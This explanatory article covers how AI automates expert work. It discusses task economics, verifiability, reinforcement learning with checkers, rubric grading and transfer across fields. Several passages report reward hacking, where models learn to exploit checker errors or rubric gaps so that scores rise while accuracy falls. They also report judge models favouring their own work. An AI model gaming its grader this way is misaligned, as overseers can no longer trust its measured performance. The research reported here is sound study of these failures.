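# Which fields of expert work AI automates first, and what sets the pace

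## What does it mean for AI to take over expert work?

Expert work is work that people can normally do only after long training, such as writing software, auditing accounts, drafting contracts, diagnosing disease or proving theorems. Artificial intelligence has begun to take over parts of it, mostly through large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and code and can then write documents and programs or answer questions. Developers call such a model an agent when it is connected to other software and can carry out a long series of actions with little supervision. Automation has moved much faster in some fields than in others, with software engineering well ahead. Some explanations attribute this order to features of the work itself: how quickly people can tell whether a result is good, how accurately a computer can simulate the job, how easily people can undo mistakes,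 and how much of the work already takes place on a computer.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break occupations down into tasks, which are units of work with a recognisable output. An accountant in a small practice might record a client's transactions, match the ledger against the bank statement, prepare the tax return, decide how to treat an unusual transaction where the rules are unclear, count stock, and advise the owner on whether to close a branch. These tasks differ in what they require, since matching a ledger to a bank statement only involves comparing two files, while counting stock involves going to the warehouse. The question of whether AI can do a particular task therefore usually has a sensible answer, even though the question of whether it can "do accounting" does not.

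Jobs can also change a good deal while keeping the same title. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, studied how computers altered American work between 1960 and 1998. Their model explains 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour from 1970 to 1998, and changes in tasks within occupations account for almost half of that 60%.

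One weakness of the method is that the same task can involve different work in different jobs. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), who analysed 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, point out that drafting correspondence is template work for a legal secretary but high-stakes strategy for a chief executive. Another weakness is that tasks depend on one another. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A firm can leave each step to a person, give it to a person with AI's help, or automate it fully within an unbroken run of AI steps. In their model, comparative advantage at a single step can be a poor guide to who should do it, because the neighbouring steps also matter.

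The list of tasks that make up a job also changes. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off whatever AI can do, since the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear. *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an economic model from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, allows for this by sorting a nurse's tasks into four groups: unchanged by AI, augmented, automated, and newly created.

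### Capability, use, automation and job loss

Discussions of AI and work often treat four separate claims as one, though each can be true without the next. For tax returns, the first claim is that a model can prepare a return correctly, which is capability. The second is that accountants use it to do so. The third is that the model prepares returns that an accounting firm's staff used to prepare. This is automation, even if an accountant still reviews the returns, because reviewing is then a separate task. The fourth is that the firm employs fewer accountants.

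The gap between capability and use can be wide. In March 2026 Anthropic compared ratings of what language models could in theory do with records of what people used Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, models were rated as capable of 94% of tasks, but people were observed using Claude for 33%. Authorising drug refills, for instance, was rated fully feasible, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. The company suggests that legal constraints, software requirements and human verification can hold back the use of models for tasks they could handle.

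Neither percentage measures automation cleanly. The 94% comes from 2023 ratings of whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast, and a worker who finishes in half the time is still doing the task. The 33% counts automated use at full weight and use that assists a person at half weight, and it covers only one company's product. Researchers call estimates of how far AI could affect a task or occupation "exposure", and an exposure score alone does not show whether anyone has handed the task over to AI.

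Automating expert work does not necessarily lead to job loss. If cheaper tax returns bring in more clients, a practice may keep all its accountants. Tomei and Klein Teeselink decline to forecast net employment from their scores because the outcome depends on how many of a job's tasks AI takes over, whether the savings in wages cover the investment, and how much demand for the remaining tasks rises as prices fall.

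So far, AI's effects on employment show up more in hiring than in dismissals. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations. It did find that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations had fallen by 14% compared with 2022, though this estimate was barely statistically significant. Both can be true because a graduate who never gets a first accounting job has no previous occupation on record, and so is not counted in the survey as an unemployed accountant. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and junior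 posts made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Anthropic is not a typical employer because it builds the technology, but other companies may see similar changes later.

### When the machine is cheaper

The basic economic condition is that a firm has reason to automate a task when the machine's full cost per acceptable output falls below the worker's. The price of running the model is only one part of that cost. Written out, the condition is:

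*F/n + a + k + (1 − p)r + d < h*

Here *F* is the fixed cost of preparing the system for the task, and *n* is the number of times the firm will use it. Each attempt costs *a* to make and *k* to check. A share *p* of attempts are acceptable, and repairing one that is not costs *r*. The average damage from mistakes that the check misses is *d*. The worker's cost for the same output is *h*, which should include the worker's errors and any review they need.

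Suppose a tax return costs $60 when an accountant prepares it. Using a model costs an average of $20 per return: $1 for the model's attempt, $10 for a check, $6 for repairs (one return in five needs a $30 repair), and $3 for missed mistakes. Setting up the system costs another $50,000. For a firm with 10,000 returns, set-up adds $5 per return, so the total is $25 and automation saves money. For a firm with 500 returns, set-up adds $100 per return, so the total is $120 and the firm keeps its accountants, even though the model is equally good. If the only reliable check were to prepare the return again, automation would not save either firm money.

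*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds fixed costs, such as training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), into a general theory of automation. It shows that AI's advantage over labour depends on the scale at which a firm performs each task. Robots can perform many more tasks than they can perform at a competitive cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that they can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

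*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats the costs of production and checking separately instead of adding them together. In its model, a task is worth automating when the machine's cost falls below the wage, but safe to automate only if a person can also verify the output within a set budget. The distinction matters because a firm can automate a task that passes the first test but fails the second.

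### How a model learns a task, and four features that matter

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practice. A model that already has broad knowledge receives a task, such as producing a balanced ledger from a set of invoices, and makes many attempts. A checker, which may be a program, another model, a person or a real-world result, gives each attempt a score. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. The software setting in which the model practises is called a training environment. Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe start-ups that build whole virtual workplaces for this purpose, with an email inbox, a messaging account, coding tools and a web browser. People have to supply the environment and the scores, even though they don't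 have to explain to the model how to do the work.

Four features of a task affect how well this goes and how readily a firm can deploy the finished model.

**Verification speed** is how long it takes to learn whether an output is good, including any wait for results. A program can check immediately whether a ledger balances, but an aggressive reading of tax law may look fine until an inspector challenges it years later.

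**Simulation fidelity** is how closely the training environment reproduces the situations and consequences of the real job. Invented invoices can be very similar to real ones, but an invented business owner deciding whether to close a branch has nothing at stake.

**Reversibility** is how easily and completely people can undo a mistake once they notice it. An accountant can correct a draft entry in seconds and amend a filed return at some expense, but cannot recall an audit opinion that investors have already acted on.

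**Digital work** is work whose inputs, tools and outputs are all available to software. Bank reconciliation is digital work, but counting stock is not, unless warehouse sensors already record the quantities.

Each feature acts twice:

| | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification speed** | Quick scores allow more rounds of practice in the same time | Staff can reject a bad output before anyone relies on it |
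| **Simulation fidelity** | Practice includes the difficulties that the real job will bring | Skills from practice hold up on real cases, and a firm can rehearse before going live |
| **Reversibility** | The model can practise on real systems and start again after a mistake; without it, developers need a simulation | Mistakes cost less, so a firm can let the model act with less supervision |
| **Digital work** | Past files supply examples, and developers can build the environment from ordinary software | The model can reach the records, use the tools and deliver the result itself |

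A task can be easy to train a model on but hard to hand over to it. Tax returns whose audits ended long ago give a model an immediate score in training, but the outcome of this year's return may take years to arrive. A model can practise drug doses on simulated patients without harming anyone, but a hospital cannot take back a wrong dose.

The features also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them sets the pace. Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a language model score tasks on eight dimensions, which included verification, ease of simulation, density of feedback and access to tools, but not reversibility. Across the tasks that software could perform, one common factor accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, and access to tools varied most independently. Some of that overlap may come from the method, since the model scored all eight dimensions in a single response.

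### From routine work to checkable work

The expected order of automation used to be different. For Autor and colleagues the dividing line ran between routine tasks, which a machine can carry out by following explicit rules, and nonroutine ones, for which nobody knows the rules well enough to program them. They wrote output as

*Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>*

with *L<sub>R</sub>* for routine labour, *L<sub>N</sub>* for nonroutine labour, *C* for computer capital and *β* for a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers simply add together, so one can replace the other, and the pay for routine tasks falls along with the price of computing. Nonroutine labour enters separately and becomes more productive as computing grows. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. People do both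 easily without being able to explain how, a difficulty that the philosopher Michael Polanyi had put as "We can know more than we can tell."

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) concluded that, with enough data, computers could do almost any task, routine or not, except those that depend on perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical classifier to extend those judgements to 702. The estimated probability of automation was 99% for tax preparers, 94% for accountants and auditors, 48% for computer programmers, 4.7% for mathematicians, 4.2% for application software developers and 3.5% for lawyers.

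But by March 2026, computer programmers ranked first in Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, with 75% of their tasks covered. This is evidence against using creativity to predict which field would change first. It does not quite refute Frey and Osborne's earlier figures, because they were estimating whether a whole occupation could be automated, and programmers can keep their jobs while AI does most of their tasks. Frey and Osborne's text also differs from their classifier's results, suggesting that much of software engineers' work might soon be open to automation.

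Reinforcement learning helps explain the shift. It needs only a way to recognise a good result, while rule-based programming needs someone who can state how to do the task. People can often recognise a good result without being able to explain how to produce it. Catalini and colleagues therefore replace the distinction between routine and nonroutine work with one between measurable and non-measurable work. They note that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that users could judge in seconds. This passing observation fits their theory but does not test it. Both accounts predict early automation for data entry, which is routine and easy to check. Their predictions differ for a task like proving a theorem. The older account implies that people will keep doing it because no one can write down the steps in advance, while the newer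 one predicts early automation because a computer can check the finished proof.

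## Why does AI improve fastest where answers can be checked automatically?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so models get the most practice on tasks that a program can score cheaply. The best-known prediction based on this comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means more than quick to check, and he lists five conditions:

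1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only sorting them into right and wrong.

One task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can quickly confirm that the eleven fit without overlapping, and everyone agrees that a smaller outer hexagon is better. A new diet, by contrast, is easy to propose, but finding out whether it makes a population healthier takes years.

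Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* (2025). For a model to practise a task, he wrote, the environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. A coding exercise meets all three conditions because a program can restore the original files and rerun the tests thousands of times. A negotiation with a real client fails the first because the client remembers the last offer.

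The economist Daron Acemoglu had already drawn a related distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Easy-to-learn tasks have a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right action depends heavily on context, and there may be no clear measure of success to learn from. He expected AI to bring smaller productivity gains in these tasks.

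Human experts also depend on good feedback. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded that professionals develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they can learn those cues through practice with quick, clear feedback. They cite an earlier review that found real expertise among chess masters, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Auditors appeared on both lists, and may be much better with hard data such as accounts receivable than with signs of fraud. The stockbrokers' record suggests that quick feedback is not enough, because share prices provide it within seconds. Kahneman and Klein doubt that public information contains cues that predict how a particular stock will do. If they are right, stockbrokers can learn little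 from that feedback.

### How a score changes the model

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming exercise and two of them pass the tests. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation, gives each pass a score of 1 and each failure a score of 0, then compares every attempt with the rest of its group. The formula, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) set out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, is essentially:

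*A = (r − m) / σ*

Here *r* is the attempt's score, *m* is the group's mean score and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, and larger values have more influence. If only one attempt had passed, it would have got about +2.65, so a success has more influence when it is rarer.

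If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, every value of *A* is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. (In practice, the formula includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will get at least one pass in only about 8% of such groups. The other 92% use computing time but teach it nothing. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a mathematical model of this process, a language model that never produces a right answer to a problem never begins to learn it. Training of this kind mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally.

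Developers therefore need some way to produce the first successes. They can start with easier versions of the task. In *RLVE* (2025), each training environment has a question template, a problem generator and an answer checker. For a sorting exercise, a difficulty setting controls the length of the list. Developers can also use a graded score. If none of eight programs passes all ten tests, but one passes six and the rest pass fewer, a score based on the share of tests passed will still favour that one, which is why Wei's fifth condition matters.

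### Speed, and the number of rounds

Suppose training requires a million checks. If a program takes 2 seconds for each, 1,000 machines can finish in about 33 minutes. If an expert takes 30 minutes for each, the checks would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. A thousand experts could finish in three months, but at $100 an hour they would cost $50 million, and the developer might want to repeat the checks for the next model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, makes the more general point that the source of a judgement determines its cost, how often developers can get it, and how much the resulting score can prove.

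Waiting for an outcome is a different problem from the effort of checking it. A model learns in rounds, so that each round of attempts reflects what it learned from the previous one. A million attempts might consist of 1,000 rounds of 1,000 attempts each. If each check takes 2 seconds, 1,000 machines can check a whole round in 2 seconds. If the outcome takes five years to arrive, 1,000 rounds would take 5,000 years, and a developer could complete only four rounds in twenty years. More staff and machines would allow more attempts in each round, but they wouldn't let the developer complete more rounds.

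Using old cases with known outcomes, such as long-settled tax returns, avoids some of the wait. These cases work well for predictions but less well for decisions, because the records show only what followed from the decision somebody made. For example, the file on a lost lawsuit doesn't show whether a different defence would have won.

### When the checker makes mistakes

An error rate that seems small can be serious when the model rarely succeeds. Take a checker that passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, then 1,000 of every 10,000 attempts are right and 950 of those pass, while 9,000 are wrong and 450 of those pass. A passed answer is therefore right 68% of the time. If the model succeeds on only 1% of attempts, 95 right answers pass along with 495 wrong ones, and a passed answer is right only 16% of the time. In general, the share of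 passed answers that are right is

*st / (st + (1 − s)f)*

where *s* is the model's success rate, *t* is the share of right answers that pass and *f* is the share of wrong answers that pass.

The 16% figure would be a serious problem for a firm that relied on this checker to approve finished work. Training can cope better, because each right answer still has a 95% chance of a reward and each wrong answer has only a 5% chance. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the direction of learning depends on the difference between these two rates, *t − f*, which here is 0.90. The model improves if the difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. When they trained a small model on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted scores, learning reversed at a difference close to zero. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*,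 also corrupted scores in programming tasks. On average, noise rates of up to 20% left results within 1 percentage point of training with clean scores, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

These results mostly concern random mistakes. If the 495 wrong answers that pass have nothing in common, the model has no pattern to learn from them. But if many of them pass because of a feature that the checker wrongly rewards, training will make that feature more common. More wrong answers then pass, and the checker's error rate rises well above its initial 5%.

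Across the studies they review, Gupta and Joshi find that a checker's random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also reduce final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous because they can make real performance stall or collapse while the measured score keeps rising, sometimes even when the errors were rare at the start. They add that developers may not expect this because most published error rates come from testing a checker on a fixed set of answers, but the answers keep changing during training.

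A checker's typical mistake depends on what it tests. Programs that compare an answer with a key often reject right answers in an unexpected format, while software tests often accept programs that are wrong. Even a computer-checked proof establishes only the formal statement someone wrote down, which may not be what they meant. Rad and colleagues expect software tests to become less complete as programming problems get harder. If so, checkers will become less accurate on tasks where models rarely succeed, which is where their accuracy matters most, as the 16% figure shows.

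### AlphaEvolve and the use of an exact score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by repeated trial, shows how much AI can do with a very good checker (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any candidate. Language models suggest changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and some of the better versions go into the next request to the models. If the goal is a large network of points with no triangles, for instance, the function could count the connections and subtract a penalty for every triangle.

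The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than with Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, later tested it on 67 problems and found that it excels when a problem has a smooth score that it can improve a little at a time, and sometimes struggles otherwise. Their paper is especially useful because it includes the failures. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a summary of a further year's work, lists only successes, such as delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than the previous best and more accurate DNA sequencing. The range of uses is still impressive, and all of them produce a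 result that a computer can measure.

The verifier's law is about training, and AlphaEvolve doesn't train the language models it uses, so it tests the law less directly than it may appear to. Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes AlphaEvolve's kind of search from training by reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve searches for a solution to one problem and can check every candidate on that problem. Reinforcement learning trains a model on many problems with known answers, in the hope that it will then do well on new problems whose answers nobody has. Tax advice requires skill that carries over to new cases, while an engineer looking for a better chip layout may need only one good answer.

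AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of suggestions from language models and needed each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, so Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate each one. Better models may therefore make slower checks practical. But unless many machines can share each evaluation, slow checks still reduce the number of times the system can build on its own improvements. The project did not cover tasks that need experiments by hand.

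Someone also has to decide what to measure. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to find the constraints and scores that would lead to valid solutions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this work remains even when checking is perfect, because someone who can recognise a correct output may still not know what to ask for.

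### How good is the evidence for the law?

Wei calls the ease of training AI on a task "proportional" to the task's verifiability, but he gives no scale for either and no data comparing them. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also points out that a benchmark that failed his first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so hard-to-check tasks are mostly missing from the evidence. Without them, nobody can tell whether AI improves more slowly when checking is difficult. Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scores suggest that checkable tasks also tend to have other advantages.

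The one-sentence version of the law is also too strong. A program can check a password guess instantly and without error, but the result doesn't show whether one wrong guess is closer than another. If the password is long and random, a model will practically never guess it, so it will have no successes to learn from. Wei's fifth condition covers this case, but the one-sentence version omits it. A more defensible claim is that better checking speeds up learning on tasks where a model already succeeds sometimes or where a checker can reward partial progress.

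### Is checking easier than producing?

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. A Sudoku puzzle may take half an hour to solve and a few seconds to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also suggests, less convincingly, that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that photographs load, but not that the site keeps private messages private.

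AI safety researchers disagree about how generally checking work is easier than doing it, because the answer affects how far people can delegate work to AI that they couldn't do themselves. Sceptics argue that in computer science, the belief that checking is easier owes much to a class of problems called NP, which is defined, roughly, as the problems whose solutions are quick to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

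Critics of this example reply that a customer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the customer can ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it stops. Similarly, multiplying two very large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the product may find it extremely hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the primes, the check is quick.

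Hidden faults are harder to check for. A careful programmer can write secure software by sticking to methods they understand, but a reviewer of unfamiliar code has to rule out every possible attack. Optimists argue that anyone who finds a weakness can demonstrate it by breaking in, so AI systems could search for weaknesses and people could confirm them. But sceptics seem right that confirming the reported weaknesses doesn't prove there are no others. This matters particularly for training, because reinforcement learning rewards any output the checker accepts, including output with faults it cannot detect.

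Experiments with language models give the optimists some support. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The comparison slightly favors checking, since a model that approved every step would match its own success rate without checking anything. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that using a model to check answers helped more with Sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems and one type of logic problem than with the other tasks it examined.

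People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. Kim notes that without the key, checking a bare answer can be almost as hard as solving the problem. How easily a task can be checked therefore depends partly on how much someone has invested in preparing the checks, and a profession with enough money at stake may acquire checkers it now lacks. AI can do some of this work. *Veritas* (2026) observes that most tasks collected from real use come without a checker, and presents a system that writes checkers automatically. On a set of command-line tasks, the AI-written checkers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accepted wrong solutions.

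Preparation helps less when experts disagree about what a good answer is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if some of the disagreement cannot be resolved, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate. Two experienced lawyers may disagree about whether a contract clause is too aggressive, for example, and a faster checker would not settle which of them is right.

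## Can AI learn expert work that has no automatic check?

Much professional work has no automatic check comparable to running code to see whether it works. No program can confirm, for example, that a legal memo gives good advice. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored tasks on eight features, verification had one of the two lowest scores. Developers still train models for such work. They can have a model grade answers against experts' criteria, train on mathematics and code in the hope that the skill carries over, or use records of what experts did and how users reacted. If these methods work well enough, the lack of an automatic check will delay automation but not prevent it.

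### Turning quality into a checklist

A rubric replaces one hard question, whether a piece of work is good, with several easier ones. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 legal and financial tasks and gave each task 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10. A negative weight marks something a good answer avoids.

PRBench is a test, but developers can use the same kind of rubric for training. The model writes several answers to a question, and a second model, the judge, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. A program then works out a score, which takes the place of the pass or fail from a software test:

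*R = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features avoided) / total weight*

All weights count as positive numbers here. Suppose a tenant wants to leave a lease early because the landlord has not repaired the roof. A lawyer writes six criteria, and the model writes two memos:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the termination clause | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Applies it to the tenant's facts | 8 | 8 | 8 |
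| States how much notice the tenant must give | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Warns what the tenant would owe if a court disagreed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommends a next step | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Relies on a repealed statute | −4 | 4 (avoided) | 4 (avoided) |
| **Score** | | **36/40 = 0.90** | **40/40 = 1.00** |

Memo B also cites a court decision that does not exist, and it is twenty pages long, while Memo A is three. No criterion covers either fault. A senior lawyer would much prefer Memo A, but if these were the only two attempts, the training formula in the previous section would give Memo B +1 and Memo A −1. The lawyer could add a criterion about invented cases, but nobody can list every way a memo might go wrong.

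Rubrics give a better training signal than a single overall mark. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with doctors' criteria for a good reply, and tested it on 1,000 others. The trained model scored 23.9% when a judge model marked each reply out of ten, 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, and 34.8% when the judge used rubrics written by people. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%, but those it wrote without reference answers led to a score of 32.0%. Experts may therefore be able to supply one good answer per question and let a model write the rubric. *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) automate more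 of the process. The second trains a rubric writer and a judge in turns, using only pairs of answers labelled with which one was preferred.

But HealthBench also grades by rubric, so it may miss the same faults as the training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this by training a small model on medical questions with an accurate judge. Its HealthBench score kept rising. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

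The likely reason is that these rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to whether an answer contained something, and only 8.6% to whether it was correct or left something out. All the judges in this comparison were models, so doctors might have rated the answers differently. Even so, a higher HealthBench score is weak evidence that a rubric-trained model gives better advice overall.

A weaker judge makes the problem worse. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge, all three stronger models rejected a growing share of the criteria it newly marked as met, rising from 39% to 65% during training. With the better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

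Changing the rubric during training seems to help. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short fiction, adding a new criterion every 100 steps and giving it half of the total weight. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compared stories in pairs instead of marking each one alone. Training with a fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred steps, but with the changing rubric the model kept improving past 1,000, and human evaluators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for rubric training, because people judged the result and fiction has no correct answer. The study doesn't show how the stories compare with a good writer's.

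### How far can a model replace an expert grader?

Whether AI can learn expert work that has no automatic check depends heavily on what the grader has to decide. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts spent over an hour on each comparison of finished work. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), graders decided only whether work on 50 professional tasks met precise criteria. People agreed with each other on 99.8% of these decisions, and a model agreed with them on 96.2%.

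Experts agree more easily on whether work meets specific criteria, but they can do so without agreeing on whether the work is good. Two lawyers can agree that a memo recommends a next step to a tenant and still disagree about whether the tenant should take it. A precise rubric shifts much of the disagreement from grading to the choice of criteria and weights. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria in PRBench as valid, but a list of valid criteria can still omit the most important one.

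In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that agreement between AI judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge was compared with. In finance, *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that giving the judge a rubric raised the correlation between its grades and an expert's from 0.204 to 0.627.

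Judges also have consistent biases. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could verify. When work failed a criterion, a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass it anyway if the work was its own. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

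Self-preference probably does more harm when people compare different models than in reinforcement learning, where all the attempts in a group come from the same model and would benefit about equally. A preference for long answers does not cancel out, because attempts differ in length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found this preference in most of the models it tested, though one preferred concise answers.

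A judge can grade each step of the work as well as the final result. Developers call a model trained to do this a process reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one that labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect. In the lease memo, it might label the reading of the termination clause correct and the next step, which misapplies the clause to the roof, incorrect. The model that wrote the memo then learns which step was wrong without waiting for a court ruling.

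Someone still has to know which steps are right, and *Fin-PRM* (2025) argues that in specialised fields this judge needs deep domain knowledge. In medicine, *MedPRMBench* (2026) cites a system that looks up information to help it judge each step, and that helped small models exceed 80% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. But exam questions come with an answer key, so this result is weak evidence about work that has none.

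### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

If training on mathematics and code also made models better at writing and advice, developers would not need an automatic check for every profession. The evidence for such transfer is mixed, and the training method matters a lot. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other areas.

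They then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests of reading, common sense, factual reliability and following instructions from 45.7% to 53.2%. More than half of that gain came from a single reading test, and the score for following instructions barely rose. Imitating a stronger model's solutions lowered the average to 29.0% or 21.1%, depending on the style of the solutions. On a planning test, both methods raised the score from 10.7% to over 65%. All of these tests have answers that a program can score, so the results cannot show whether the model would give better advice.

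Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to measuring that. They trained a small model either on mathematics with an automatic check or on ordinary chat requests. For the chat requests, a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, supplied the score. They then used another model to compare its chat answers with a fixed set of alternatives:

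| Training | Wins on open-ended chat | Score on a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 29.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2% | 79.2% |

Mathematics training improved the chat answers, but by less than half as much as training on chat. More checkable questions may not close the gap, since a model from an earlier project, trained on 46 times as many, reached only 30.3%. More surprisingly, chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, although the model was never shown a correct answer. The model that judged the chat answers may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model, so the 61.2% may be somewhat too high.

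Training a model in one field can make it worse at another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested all twelve pairings of four fields and found a gain in nine. Training on mathematics helped the other fields most, while training on database queries did the most damage to mathematics.

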